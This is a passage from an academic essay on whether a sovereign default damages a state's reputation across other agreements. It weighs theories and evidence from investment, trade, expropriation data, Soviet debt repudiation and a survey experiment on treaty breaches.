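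The burden of keeping an alliance depends mainly on whether a war breaks out and how dangerous it is. The burden of an arms control treaty depends on what rival states are building and how much inspectors would see. Neither has much to do with a shortage of dollars, so under the first condition a default should have little effect on either agreement. There is some overlap, since troops cost money and a severe slump can affect almost everything a government does. Downs and Jones themselves call trade and security agreements "central", meaning that the shocks that disrupt them often disrupt other agreements too. But if a slump is severe enough to threaten an alliance, the allies can probably see it for themselves and will learn little more from the default.

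The second condition depends on how much the government valued its credit. A poor country that relies heavily on foreign loans has much to lose by defaulting. If it defaults anyway, its partners in agreements that it values less and that depend on the same money should be alarmed. An ally that it values more than its lenders has less to fear. This may partly explain why Downs and Jones expect small and developing states to suffer serious damage to their reputations when they breach agreements, although they leave the question for later work.

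The protection of foreign investors is harder to classify. A government short of money might seize a foreign-owned mine for the same reason that it stops paying its bonds. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright, 2008) explains why a government might also default and seize property at different times, because a simple bond requires the same payment in good years and bad, while the owners of a mine receive a share of its profits.

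Suppose a country owes bondholders 20 a year and foreign owners are entitled to a fifth of its output. When output is 100, each group receives 20. If output falls to 50, the bondholders are still due 20, which is 40% of output, while the owners are due only 10. The slump makes the debt harder to pay and the foreign firms less profitable to seize. A desperate government might seize them anyway, but an opportunistic one would do better to wait for a boom. In Tomz and Wright's model, strongly risk-averse governments expropriate in bad times, and less risk-averse ones expropriate in good times.

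Tomz and Wright use the model to predict what history should look like if reputations are general. They call the rewards for honouring contracts "prizes". Prizes are narrow if a government that defaults loses only the benefits of good relations with lenders, and broad if cheating either lenders or foreign firms spoils relations with both. When prizes are broad, a government that has cheated one group has little left to lose by cheating the other, so it should cheat both at once. In their simulations with broad prizes, default and expropriation almost always coincided. Peru in the 1980s seems to fit this pattern, and Cole and Kehoe used it to illustrate their theory. President Alan García defaulted in 1985, then expropriated foreign oil companies and, a couple of years later, banks and insurers.

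Tomz and Wright assembled data on defaults and expropriations from 1929 to 2004, counting forced sales and forced changes to contracts as expropriation, as well as outright seizure. Defaults peaked in the 1930s and the 1980s, while expropriations peaked in the 1970s. This is roughly what one would expect if lenders and foreign firms judged governments separately.

This evidence is not conclusive, as Tomz and Wright acknowledge. Direct investment made up a larger share of the foreign money in developing countries in the 1970s, so governments had more of it to seize. Lending then grew, and in the 1980s governments had more debt to default on. The waves might therefore reflect what governments could seize or default on at the time. We also cannot tell what either group believed from the fact that governments did not cheat both at once. A mining company might have become much more wary after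 a default even if the government never seized its mine.

But *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (Tomz and Wright, 2007) found that bad times do not explain every default. When a government defaults in a reasonably good year, outsiders cannot easily attribute the default to a shortage of money. Until they find another cause, they cannot apply the first condition, because they do not know which other promises that cause might affect.

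If Downs and Jones are right, the threat of losing trust may be much too weak to make a government repay. In the earlier illustration, a government gains 100 by defaulting, its other dealings are worth 30 a period, and losing a dealing for ever costs nine times its value per period. Suppose now that only convertibility and trade credit share the default's source of cost, and that they are worth 5 of the 30. Even if the government loses all of that value for ever, the loss is only

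*9 × 5 = 45*

so default pays. The fear of losing these dealings could support a debt of 45, but not one of 100.

The government would repay only if a default would end dealings worth a little over 11 a period. Losses could reach that level if investor protection were among the affected promises and worth about 7 more. But partners may not end their dealings entirely. If each affected dealing instead loses 53% of its value, as in the earlier mining company example, dealings worth about 21 of the 30 would have to be affected. Whether the government repays therefore depends heavily on whether foreign investors take a default as evidence of how it will treat them.

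### Why some trust may carry over anyway

Guzman accepts that states could have several reputations but finds it implausible that these would be completely separate. Brewster reports that in his later book he argues that observers can at least infer from a breach that the state puts less weight on the future. Brewster disputes this argument.

This is a serious challenge to the first condition. Fighting for an ally and repaying a bond may require very different sacrifices, but in both cases the state has to decide whether to give something up now for later benefits. Suppose an alliance is worth 10 a year to a state. If the state's discount factor is 0.9, the alliance's future is worth 90, and the state will make large sacrifices to keep the alliance. If the discount factor is 0.5, that future is worth only 10. An ally who concludes from a default that the state is impatient should therefore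 worry.

Brewster replies that a breach may reveal what a government wants rather than how impatient it is, as with the imagined Green party that breaks a trade agreement and keeps its environmental ones. The example shows that Guzman's inference can fail, but not how often. The argument is also less convincing for defaults than for trade disputes, because few governments oppose repaying debt on principle, the way a Green party might oppose a trade rule. An ally that sees a default might reasonably give some weight to both impatience and an ordinary shortage of money.

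Tomz and Wright's data give some support to Guzman. Although defaults and expropriations came in separate waves, the same countries tended to commit both. Between 1929 and 2004, nearly 70% of countries either did both or did neither. Tomz and Wright calculate that a relationship this strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 samples. An investor who learns that a country has defaulted therefore has some reason to expect an expropriation there eventually, though not necessarily soon.

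The correlation does not prove that one trait is responsible. Poverty or political instability could lead a country both to default and to expropriate, and countries that existed throughout the period had more time to do both than countries that became independent in the 1960s. Whatever the reason, if defaulters tend to expropriate and the mining company cannot observe the underlying cause directly, a default is useful evidence of the risk of expropriation.

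Observers may also make fewer distinctions between agreements than Downs and Jones's rule requires. To follow it, a government would have to track how reliable each state is in each kind of agreement, estimate how much the state values each kind and judge whether the same shocks affect them. Downs and Jones concede that governments may not be able to do this. A firm choosing among thirty countries might check only which of them pay their debts. It would then avoid some countries that would have treated it well, but identifying them might cost more than the firm would gain. If observers judge this way, a default would damage trust more widely than a perfectly informed observer would think reasonable.

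### Which government the lesson is about

Short-lived governments make a state's decisions, though the argument so far has treated the state as a single actor with a fixed attitude to the future. Brewster adds that how far ahead a government looks changes with its prospects. A dictator may plan for decades when his support is secure, but only for weeks when he faces an uprising. Political parties last longer than leaders, but they also have to win the next election. We also can't work out afterwards how far ahead a government was looking. Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany for about seven years, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election, and he may have expected it too.

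This complicates Guzman's point about impatience. If a government defaults because it expects to fall, its impatience threatens all its agreements, and every partner has reason to be wary. But the threat lasts only as long as that government, and partners may soon trust the country again under a new government, as in Brewster's Guantanamo example. A default could therefore damage trust in all the state's dealings and still do the state little harm, because the loss of trust is brief.

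Even a government that expects to stay in power may not protect the state's overall reputation. In *State Reputation as a Public Good*, William Phelan (2009) argues that states will not generally keep costly promises to protect it unless someone at home can capture the gains or domestic politics can solve the collective action problem. Exporters, the army and the finance ministry might all benefit if foreigners trusted the state more, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. Exporters may therefore not campaign for higher taxes to repay bondholders, even if a default would make their own contracts harder to negotiate.

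Brewster raises a further problem for agreements on shared goods, which a separate reputation may not protect. Suppose a state misses its emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The other members could refuse to sign further climate agreements with it, but that would harm the climate more than the original breach did. They might do better to offer it help or an easier target. Human rights treaties have a similar weakness, since governments with the worst records are still regularly invited to join new ones. If a breach damages a state's reputation only within the same field, the state has little to fear. Reputation would deter it only if the breach also led to losses in another field, such as trade.

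Bondholders are in much the same position, because a state that defaults has little to fear from lenders alone if it can save abroad. The people whose distrust would hurt it deal with it on matters other than lending, and Downs and Jones think most of them should not react to the default.

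## Whether lost investment and trade show a loss of trust

Downs and Jones describe what outsiders ought to conclude from a default, which may differ from how outsiders actually behave. After a default, foreign firms tend to invest less in the country, its trade shrinks, and its private companies find it harder to borrow abroad. All of this could happen without anyone trusting the government less, so it is weaker evidence for a general reputation than it first seems.

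### Four explanations for the same losses

Cole and Kehoe's argument holds only if people who never lent to the defaulting state deal with it less because they trust it less.

A linkage penalty punishes a state in one area to force it to change its conduct in another, whether or not the punisher thinks the state is unreliable. A creditor country might block imports of a defaulter's coffee until the defaulter resumes debt payments, even if officials don't expect to be cheated in the coffee trade.

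A default can also reveal bad news about the economy, as in Sandleris's model. A foreign brewer might cancel plans for a factory because it now expects to sell less beer, even though it trusts the government as much as before.

Finally, a slump may cause both the default and the losses. If the price of a country's main export collapses, the government may be unable to pay its debts and households may be unable to afford imports. Trade would then have fallen even if the government had paid its bondholders.

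These explanations differ in who should withdraw, when, and from what.

| Explanation | Who withdraws | When | From what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost trust | Anyone who relies on the government's promises, from any country | After the default, until the government rebuilds its record or a new one replaces it | Dealings in which the government could cheat them next, such as mines |
| Linkage penalty | Creditor countries and any allies they recruit | While the debt is in dispute | Whatever hurts the defaulter most and costs the punisher least |
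| Bad news | Anyone whose profits depend on the local economy | Once the default reveals the news | Investment and sales aimed at local customers |
| Slump | Everyone, including local firms | Before the default as well as after it | Imports and investment, until incomes recover |

Downs and Jones suggest a test for telling a linkage penalty from lost trust. A partner that has lost trust withdraws from the dealings in which it fears the next breach, while a punisher cuts whichever dealings will hurt the defaulter. A boycott of the country's copper would be a penalty, because a buyer who pays on delivery runs almost no risk from the government. Refusing to build a copper mine is harder to interpret, because it hurts the country but also protects the investor from a government that might seize the mine.

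The test therefore works better for trade than for investment. With investment, it helps more to know which countries' firms stay away.

### Which investors stay away

Foreign direct investment is the money firms spend on building or buying businesses abroad. Fuentes and Saravia (2010), in *Sovereign defaulters*, asked whether it falls from every country after a default, or only from the countries the government failed to pay. They identified the unpaid creditors from the records of the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that jointly renegotiates what other governments owe them, so their study covers defaults on official loans, not bonds.

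In the working-paper version, Fuentes and Saravia use 10,441 yearly observations of investment flows between pairs of countries from 1980 to 2003. About 162 of the pairs are a debtor and a creditor that renegotiated. They compare each pair with itself in other years and adjust for income, the quality of institutions, International Monetary Fund programmes, currency crises and the business cycle in both countries.

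If all investing countries are treated alike, a default appears to reduce investment from each by about 0.05% of the defaulter's output. When creditors are considered separately, investment from a creditor country falls by about 0.07% of output, which is as large as the average flow in the whole sample. Investment from other countries rises by about 0.05%, but this estimate is imprecise and the true change could be zero.

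Fuentes and Saravia conclude that creditors punish defaulters. A slump, bad news about the economy or a fully general loss of trust should deter investors from every country, not only those from creditor countries. A general loss of trust should have this effect because the mining company in the earlier illustration had reason to worry whether or not its home government had lent anything.

The contrast between creditors and other countries may be smaller than it looks, because the study measures changes as a share of the defaulter's output. In 742 of the 749 cases in which a country defaulted on a particular creditor, the creditor was a rich country. Investment in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, averaged 0.12% of the recipient's output when it came from a rich country and 0.01% when it came from one of the OECD's poorer members. If every investor halved its investment,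 the average rich country's would fall by 0.06% of output and the average poorer member's by 0.005%. Creditors would then seem to react much more strongly, even though every country had cut by the same proportion. This could account for part of the gap, but it cannot explain why investment from other countries rose.

### Whether the creditors were punishing anyone

Calling the lost investment "punishment" also needs some support, because private firms make these investments and a government cannot simply order them to stop. Fuentes and Saravia offer a possible mechanism. In 2006 an Argentine newspaper reported diplomats' complaints that firms from their countries could not invest in Argentina because they could not get insurance while the country left its Paris Club debt unpaid.

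An insurer might refuse to cover investments in Argentina in order to press the government to pay, which would be a linkage penalty. Or it might refuse because it expects Argentina to cause further losses, which would be lost trust. In both cases, a firm that wanted to build a factory there would not do so, even if its own opinion of the Argentine government had not changed. So one insurer's decision can reduce investment by firms across a creditor country.

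If the creditors wanted to hurt the defaulter, they could also have turned away investment from its firms. This would count as a penalty under Downs and Jones's test, because it would not protect anyone from the next breach. Fuentes and Saravia looked for this effect and found that defaulters' investment in the countries they had failed to pay was slightly higher than usual.

The timing does not fit a penalty very well either. A penalty meant to extract payment should end once the two sides settle. Fuentes and Saravia date each default by the Paris Club renegotiation, when a settlement is usually close, but they found that investment from creditor countries remained lower if there had been a default in the previous five years. They found no clear effect from defaults six to ten years back. This pattern is consistent with a gradual recovery of trust. But many debtors renegotiated repeatedly,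 including Argentina, which did so five times between 1985 and 1992, so some of these disputes may have remained unsettled throughout.

These results are consistent with a kind of lost trust that neither Cole and Kehoe nor Downs and Jones describe. Investors may judge a government's promises by who would be harmed if they were broken, instead of by subject. After a government defaults on France, a French firm may conclude that the government is willing to impose losses on the French, while a firm from a country that was not a creditor may think the default is irrelevant to it. The French firm's inference is weak because the Paris Club's rules require all the creditor governments to share the losses. The default is therefore little evidence of how the government will treat France in particular, though it does show that the government is willing to impose losses on creditor countries as a group.

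### Whether creditors know more

Perhaps people in creditor countries are better informed. Their officials attend the negotiations, their banks follow the debtor's accounts, and their newspapers cover the default. Their firms might then withdraw because they understand the danger, while less informed firms from elsewhere stay.

Better information should make creditors' opinions vary more, but it should not make them more pessimistic on average than outsiders who know about the default. Extra information can make an observer more forgiving as well as more suspicious. In the earlier illustration, an outsider who saw the default put the chance that the state was reliable at 0.31. Suppose that creditors also learn whether the government had run out of money, and that they put the chance at 0.5 if it had and 0.12 if it had not. If both findings are equally likely, their average estimate is still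 0.31.

The explanation therefore works only if outsiders fail to notice the default or don't understand what it implies. A small exporter might miss this, but a firm about to spend hundreds of millions on a mine would probably check. Creditors might also have seen the default coming, but then their firms would have left early, and Fuentes and Saravia would have measured a smaller fall at the time of the renegotiation.

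A better test would be whether the countries with the most money at stake withdrew the most, since they have the most reason to watch the debtor closely. Fuentes and Saravia could not run this test because the Paris Club publishes only the total that each debtor renegotiates, not what it owes to each creditor.

### The same pattern among lenders

*Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) finds a similar split in lending between the victims of a default and everyone else. It traces 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign creditors provided to public borrowers in 120 developing countries between 1970 and 2020. More than half of a defaulter's private lenders never lend to it again. But 45% of defaulters borrow within a year from a lender to which they owed nothing. The median wait for any new private loan is nine months, much shorter than the four and a half years that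 older research suggested.

After Ecuador defaulted in 1999, some of its old lenders stopped lending to it while others continued, and several banks made their first loans to it during the default or just afterwards. The usual measure of whether a state can borrow is whether its total debt to private foreign creditors is rising. By that measure, Ecuador could not borrow again until 2005, because it was repaying other creditors faster than it was taking out new loans.

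The new lenders may not have thought well of Ecuador. Graf von Luckner and Horn find that most new lending after a default comes from creditors that specialise in countries in distress. These creditors may share the old lenders' low opinion of the government but be more willing to take the risk. New credit also falls by 53% on average, although the economic crises that often accompany defaults may cause some of that fall.

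The same could be true of foreign investment. If firms from creditor countries leave and assets become cheap, bolder firms from elsewhere may buy those assets even if they trust the government no more than the firms that left. This would explain the rise in investment from other countries, which Sandleris calls puzzling. It also means that the number of firms that withdraw is an imperfect measure of how much investors trust the government.

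### Argentina after 2019

The best recent evidence on investment comes from a single default. Argentina announced in December 2019 that it would restructure its debt, and settled with foreign creditors in September 2020. Cho and Joo (2024), in *Sovereign Default and FDI Transactions*, counted the new projects American firms started there. They used the number of projects rather than their value because firms had disclosed the value of only about a quarter of them.

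Cho and Joo used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the default. They built a weighted blend of other countries that matched Argentina's record of American investment between 2003 and 2018. Peru made up 40% of the blend, Costa Rica 23% and Switzerland 20%. They then compared Argentina with the blend in later years.

In 2021 and 2022, American firms started about 60% fewer projects in Argentina than in the blend, or roughly 29 fewer a year. When Cho and Joo applied the same method to each of the other countries, only 6% to 8% showed a gap as large. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though chance cannot be ruled out.

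The gap was widest after Argentina had settled with its bondholders. This is evidence against the idea that the gap was a penalty meant to make Argentina pay them, though Cho and Joo suspect that the pandemic hid the effect in 2020. Nearly all of the gap was outside manufacturing. Lost trust could produce this pattern, because mines and power stations depend heavily on the government's promises. A slump could also produce it, because many service businesses sell only to local customers.

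Cho and Joo's method also counts anything else that affected Argentina but not the blend after 2018 as an effect of the default. The United States was one of the main creditors, so the study cannot show whether firms from countries that had lent Argentina nothing also stayed away. It confirms that investors from a creditor country withdrew, but does not help explain why.

### How much a slump explains

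A slump may explain the lost investment and trade, and it is hard to rule out because most defaults happen during one. Sandleris examined 76 defaults between 1980 and 2010. Growth averaged 3.1% three years before the default, 1.1% the year before, −0.5% in the year itself and 3.5% two years after. Using quarterly figures, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Ugo Panizza found that output usually falls before a default and stops falling at about the time it happens.

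If lost trust caused the downturn, the downturn should follow the default. Investors might see a default coming and leave in advance, but then output should not begin to recover just when the government defaults and confirms their fears.

Borensztein and Panizza tried to separate the default from the conditions that led to it. They used standard economic warning signs to estimate how likely each developing country was to default in a given year, then split default into a predicted part and an unpredicted part. The predicted part was associated with growth about 1.4 percentage points lower, and the unpredicted part with growth about 1 point lower.

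Borensztein and Panizza suggest that the unpredicted part may reflect the cost of defaults that look unjustified. One would expect such a cost if trust mattered. But a default may also be unpredicted because of a drought or a political crisis that the warning signs did not reflect, and either would reduce growth whatever anyone thought of the government. The result therefore does not show that lost trust was the cause.

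### Trade does not follow the creditors

Trade should give a clearer answer, since so much of it requires little trust in the government. In *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (2002), Andrew Rose proposed two reasons why trade might fall after a default. Creditors may restrict it to deter others from defaulting, or the credit that finances it may become scarce. Borensztein and Panizza report his finding that after a Paris Club renegotiation, trade between debtors and their creditors fell by about 8% a year, and the decline lasted 15 years.

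A fall in a defaulter's trade with its unpaid creditors looks like a linkage penalty only if its trade with other countries held up. *Is it punishment?* (Martinez and Sandleris, 2011) tests this with a gravity equation, which predicts the trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. The paper adds one term for the effect of a default on all the defaulter's trade, and another for any extra effect on its trade with the creditors it failed to pay.

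Sandleris reports that total trade fell by about 3.2% a year in the first five years after a default, or almost 16% altogether. Trade with the unpaid creditors did not fall significantly more than other trade, and most of the decline was in trade with countries that were not creditors. Martinez and Sandleris also found little sign that the major creditor countries, including those that had lost nothing in the particular default, punished defaulters as a group.

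So the pattern Fuentes and Saravia found for investment does not hold for trade. The lack of open sanctions also supports this. Sandleris counts 116 defaults on private creditors and 269 on official ones over about thirty years, and finds it hard to name one after which a creditor country openly imposed substantial trade sanctions.

Creditors have used trade to put pressure on defaulters in other periods. When Germany defaulted on its foreign debts in the 1930s, its creditors responded with very different trade policies. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign defaults and international trade*, attribute the differences partly to how much economic leverage each creditor had over Germany. This fits a linkage penalty better than a loss of trust, because leverage matters a great deal to whether a creditor's threat will work but should not affect how far the creditor trusts Germany.

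Historians disagree about how often states that defaulted between 1870 and 1914 faced sanctions. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt, 2021) describes one study that put a defaulter's chance of suffering extreme sanctions at about one in three. It also describes Michael Tomz's search of tens of thousands of newspaper clippings collected by British bondholders, which found hardly any mention of sanctions. The two findings may be compatible, because a threat might work without anyone writing about it. Eberhardt concludes that why trade and investment change after modern defaults remains unclear.

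### Imports, exports and the identity of the victim

Rose also suggested that trade falls after a default because trade finance becomes scarce. Borensztein and Panizza found that trade credit falls after a default, and by more than trade does, but mainly in the first two years. They reasoned that if scarce credit were the main reason for the fall in trade, adjusting for credit should shrink the estimated effect of default on trade, but the estimate hardly changed. Their figures covered only credit that the governments of rich countries had issued or guaranteed, so they may have missed much of the shortage.

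Marchesi, Okatan and Essers, in *Sovereign Defaults and Trade*, reach a different conclusion with data on 128 developing countries from 1980 to 2019. They separate imports from exports, and defaults on foreign creditors from defaults on domestic ones. After a default on foreign creditors, imports fall sharply and stay low, especially imports of machinery and other capital goods. Foreign lending to the country's private firms also falls, as does longer-term insurance for exporters who sell to the country on credit. The country's own exports do not change significantly.

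Downs and Jones's test is useful here. A creditor that wanted to hurt the defaulter would stop buying its exports, which would cost the country foreign currency without putting the creditor at risk. But foreigners keep buying those exports and pull back from selling the country expensive machinery on credit, where they could well lose money again.

That is closer to lost trust than to a penalty, but it may not be a judgement about the country's honesty. A turbine seller may worry only that the country has no dollars to pay. This is consistent with Downs and Jones's view that trust should fall only in related agreements.

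A country that can no longer borrow has to buy less from abroad or sell more, so some of the fall in imports may not reflect foreigners' beliefs about it. *Trade Dynamics in Sovereign Debt Crises* (2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, finds that exports are higher when a country restructures its debt after defaulting than when it restructures beforehand. It also finds that restructuring has a larger effect on trade where domestic demand was initially high. Both findings suggest that these countries had been spending more than they earned and had to stop.

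Comparing foreign and domestic creditors is more informative. Marchesi and colleagues find that a default on domestic creditors has only small and brief effects on imports. If foreigners held one general opinion of a government, a default on its own citizens should alarm them, but most seem not to be very concerned.

A deeper slump after foreign defaults does not seem to be the reason. In Sandleris's figures, growth in the year of default averaged −0.2% when the government defaulted only on foreign debt and −1.1% when it defaulted only on domestic debt. The domestic average comes from only 11 cases, and growth varied widely among them, but the figures provide no evidence that foreign defaults come with worse recessions.

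One reading is that foreign banks and insurers judge a government by how it treats people like themselves, so a government can default on its own citizens and keep most of its credit with foreigners. Another is that a default on foreigners directly damages the institutions that finance imports, which then have less money to lend or have to follow rules against lending to defaulters. This could happen without anyone changing their opinion of the government. The study does not show which reading is right, but neither gives much support to the hope that a general reputation will protect every class of creditor.

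The terms of a settlement also seem to matter. According to Sandleris, Carlos Arteta and Galina Hale found that private firms' foreign borrowing fell by more than 20% while their government renegotiated its debts, and stayed low for over two years afterwards. Borrowing fell less after agreements with commercial creditors than after agreements with official ones, and it did not fall after voluntary debt swaps. Lenders who care about broken promises would react this way, since a creditor who freely accepts a swap has not been cheated. But governments that can arrange voluntary swaps are probably in less trouble to begin with.

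### What default predicts about expropriation

A more direct test of whether investors have reason to lose trust is whether governments that default also expropriate. Tomz and Wright found that the same countries tended to do both, but mostly in different decades.

That finding seems to conflict with the behaviour of investors from non-creditor countries, who did not withdraw. If a default is a sign that expropriation is more likely, we would expect them to have done so.

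Investors may already have distrusted a country before it defaulted. Fuentes and Saravia compare each pair of countries with itself in other years, so their study can detect a change of opinion after a default, but not a lasting distrust that keeps investment low in every year. Tomz and Wright's correlation, by contrast, is between countries over three-quarters of a century. Both results would make sense if investors formed their opinion of a country over a long period, from its courts, its politics and its whole record, and learned little more from one default.

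How much investment a default drives away can depend heavily on the investor's prior opinion of the state. In the earlier illustration, the mining company began by putting the chance that the state was reliable at 0.8, and the default lowered its confidence in the tax promise from 0.74 to 0.35. If it had put that chance at 0.2, its confidence would have fallen from 0.26 to about 0.12. The proportional fall is about the same, but the company would probably not have planned much of a mine with a confidence of 0.26, so there would be little investment to lose.

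On this account, a general reputation could exist and still do little to make a government repay. A government that investors already distrust would lose investment every year, whether it defaulted or not. Only the additional loss from defaulting would deter it, and that loss may be small.

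## What governments and publics conclude from a broken commitment

Investors and traders may withdraw after a default for several reasons, and investment and trade figures do not show which. But diplomats sometimes write down their reasons, and researchers can ask people how much they would trust a government that has broken its word.

### Soviet Russia and the Tsar's debts

In February 1918 the new Soviet government cancelled the foreign debts of the Tsar and of the Provisional Government that had ruled Russia for most of 1917. It rejected them on principle, rather than saying it couldn't pay or offering creditors a smaller sum. If any default damages a state's general reputation, this one should have, because nobody could blame it on a bad harvest and because Downs and Jones expect people to draw broad conclusions about a new regime.

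The American government came to regard Soviet Russia as generally untrustworthy. In August 1920 Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby sent the Italian ambassador a note on the Russian advance into Poland (reproduced by George Washington University, 1920). Colby wrote that the regime rested on "the negation of every principle of honor and good faith", and that the United States could not recognise it because recognition would mean exchanging promises with a government that did not intend to keep them.

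But Colby never mentions the debts in the note. His evidence was that Soviet leaders had openly boasted of signing agreements they did not intend to honour, because they believed a promise to a non-Bolshevik government had no moral force. He also expected Soviet embassies to spread revolution, because Moscow subsidised the Third International, which promoted communist revolutions abroad.

Anyone who believed the first charge had little to learn from a default. Outsiders normally have to infer a government's type from its conduct, but Colby thought these leaders had announced theirs. Because the doctrine he described depended on who received the promise, it gave every non-communist government, but no communist one, a reason to distrust Moscow on any subject.

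Colby blamed Russia's regime, not the country. He wrote that the United States still had faith in the Russian people, and he opposed breaking up the old empire while they had no government they had chosen. As in Brewster's Guantanamo example, a new government could have immediately recovered much of the lost trust.

The Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, replied through Moscow's representative in the United States, Ludwig Martens. In *Mr. L. Martens to the Secretary of State* (1920), Chicherin denies that his government had broken any agreement. He points out that it had kept even the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, the harsh peace Germany had imposed on it in 1918. He does not mention the debts either.

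Chicherin's silence about the debts is easy to understand. Colby's suggests that they were not central to the American case, though he was writing about Poland and for a wide audience. He ordered embassies to give the note the "fullest possible publicity" (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Davis)*, 1920), so the note may not fully reflect what officials privately believed. France, which had lent the Tsar far more than the United States had, declared itself in "entire agreement" with the note's principles, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Await Italy's Note in Russo-Polish Situation*.

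### Dealing with Moscow anyway

Britain agreed to trade with Soviet Russia seven months after Colby's note. The agreement (text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Anglo-Russian Trade Pact*, 1921) required both sides to stop hostile propaganda, and Moscow in particular to stop encouraging the peoples of Asia to act against the British Empire. It left the old debts to a later peace treaty. Its full title, recorded in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1921), mentions a declaration in which the two sides recognised each other's claims.

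Britain did not need to trust Moscow much to sign. After the first year, either side could leave on six months' notice. If one side broke any of the conditions, the other could leave at once, provided it first gave the offender a chance to explain. British traders did have to rely on some Soviet promises, such as a promise not to requisition the goods they imported, but a merchant who took gold on delivery had little to fear from a broken promise.

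The old debts threatened this trade in a different way, because English courts might let creditors seize the gold and goods that Russia sent to pay for its imports. The British government promised not to seize them itself, and the agreement allowed Moscow to withdraw immediately if a court upheld a seizure for earlier debts. On the day of signing, the Soviet negotiator, Leonid Krasin, said the agreement would be useless if the courts allowed such seizures, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anglo-Russian Trade* (1921). The repudiation could therefore have ruined Soviet trade with Britain even if every British merchant had trusted Moscow.

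Even the American government let its citizens take some risks with Soviet Russia. In December 1920, four months after Colby's note, it lifted its restrictions on credit and exchange transactions with the country (Office of the Historian, 1920). It also told the mints to reject gold that showed signs of Soviet origin. A buyer who already has the gold does not need to trust the seller's promises, so under Downs and Jones's test, rejecting it looks more like a penalty than distrust. Officials may also have worried that the gold belonged to someone else.

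Germany went further than Britain. In the Treaty of Rapallo of April 1922, it restored diplomatic relations with the Soviet government and gave up its claims for nationalised property, on the condition that Moscow did not compensate other countries for similar claims. Germany seems to have worried less about the breach than about being treated worse than the other victims. It was also isolated and needed partners, so its willingness to deal with Moscow does not show that it trusted the Soviet government in general.

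Britain recognised the Soviet government in early 1924 and Italy soon followed, as TIME's *Action and procrastination on Russian recognition* reported. The debts remained unsettled for much longer. A treaty text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1986) still lists claims from the years 1917 to 1921.

### Distrust or a linkage penalty

The United States seems to have refused to recognise the Soviet government partly out of distrust and partly as a linkage penalty. Colby feared that Soviet diplomats would become agitators. Refusing to admit them protected the United States from that danger, as a government that had lost trust would want to do.

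The debts became more prominent under Colby's successor, Charles Evans Hughes. TIME reported that in December 1923 he told Moscow the United States would not "barter away its principles" for recognition. Hughes added that Moscow could compensate Americans for their property and repeal its repudiation of the debts. Refusing to recognise a government until it pays is a linkage penalty.

The United States finally recognised the Soviet Union in November 1933. Moscow promised not to interfere in American affairs, and the two governments left the debts to later negotiations, which failed. Recognition without a debt settlement suggests that the repudiation was not the main source of American distrust, since Washington would otherwise have waited for Moscow to address it. The relationship had become more valuable to the United States, which wanted export markets during the Depression and a counterweight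 to Japan.

This history is poor evidence for Cole and Kehoe's argument, but it does not refute it, because governments may deal with a partner they distrust if the deal is valuable enough or exposes them to little risk. The Soviet government also seized property, left the war and called for revolution abroad at the same time as it cancelled debts, so historians cannot isolate the effect of the default.

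### An experiment with prisoners, monuments and tariffs

In an experiment, researchers can change one broken promise and leave everything else the same. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports this kind of experiment on 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016. It distinguishes first-order beliefs, which are about what another party will do, from second-order beliefs, which are about what another party believes. An American's estimate of whether South Korea will keep a treaty is a first-order belief, and a South Korean's guess about that estimate is a second-order belief.

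The Americans read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent monitor had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces, while others read that it had kept the treaty. They all then estimated how likely South Korea was to keep a new treaty that would forbid it to destroy historical artifacts and monuments in wartime. The South Koreans read the same story but estimated what Americans would expect.

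In a second comparison, everyone read that South Korea had broken the prisoner treaty. The new treaty covered either prisoners again, artifacts or trade tariffs, and nothing else varied. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Americans' own expectation | South Koreans' guess about Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artifacts treaty: after a breach instead of compliance | −23.3 | −12.6 |
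| After a breach: artifacts treaty instead of prisoner treaty | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| After a breach: tariff treaty instead of artifacts treaty | +10.0 | +1.7 (not significant) |

The breach clearly affected more than the agreement South Korea had broken. Americans became much less confident that South Korea would protect monuments, even though monuments have little to do with prisoners. After a breach, they trusted South Korea most on tariffs and least on prisoners, with a gap of almost 15 points. This roughly fits Guzman's comparison with ripples on a lake.

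South Koreans expected Americans to be somewhat more forgiving about artifacts than about prisoners, but no more forgiving about tariffs than about artifacts. One South Korean wrote that their country had already lost the Americans' trust. But an American expected South Korea to keep the new deal because its treatment of the prisoners was "unrelated".

### What the missing baseline leaves open

We cannot tell from the tariff figures whether the breach reduced trust in South Korea on tariffs, or by how much. Nobody who read that South Korea had kept the prisoner treaty then estimated its chances of keeping a tariff treaty, so there is no baseline for comparison.

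Suppose that Americans who read about compliance had put the chance that South Korea would keep the artifacts treaty at 70%. The breach would then have lowered it to 46.7%, and the estimate for tariffs after a breach would be 56.7%. The effect of the breach on tariffs depends on what people would have said about tariffs after compliance:

- If they would also have said 70%, the breach cost 13.3 points, a little over half as much as for artifacts.
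- If they would have said 80%, because they think tariff treaties are easier to keep, the breach cost 23.3 points and the spillover did not fade at all.
- If they would have said 60%, it cost only 3.3 points.

To address this, the study asked people to explain their answers. Americans who considered a more distant subject more often said that the issues were separate than that one treaty was easier to keep. This is some evidence that the spillover fades, but people are not always good at explaining their own judgements, and the size of the effect cannot be measured from their explanations.

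The 23.3-point result has a smaller problem of the same kind. It compares people who read about a breach with people who read about good behaviour, with no control group that read about neither, so some of the gap may be trust that South Korea gained by complying. In the earlier illustration, the mining company's confidence in the tax promise started at 0.74, fell to 0.35 after a default, and would have risen to 0.88 after a repayment. The default caused only 0.39 of the 0.53 gap between those two outcomes.

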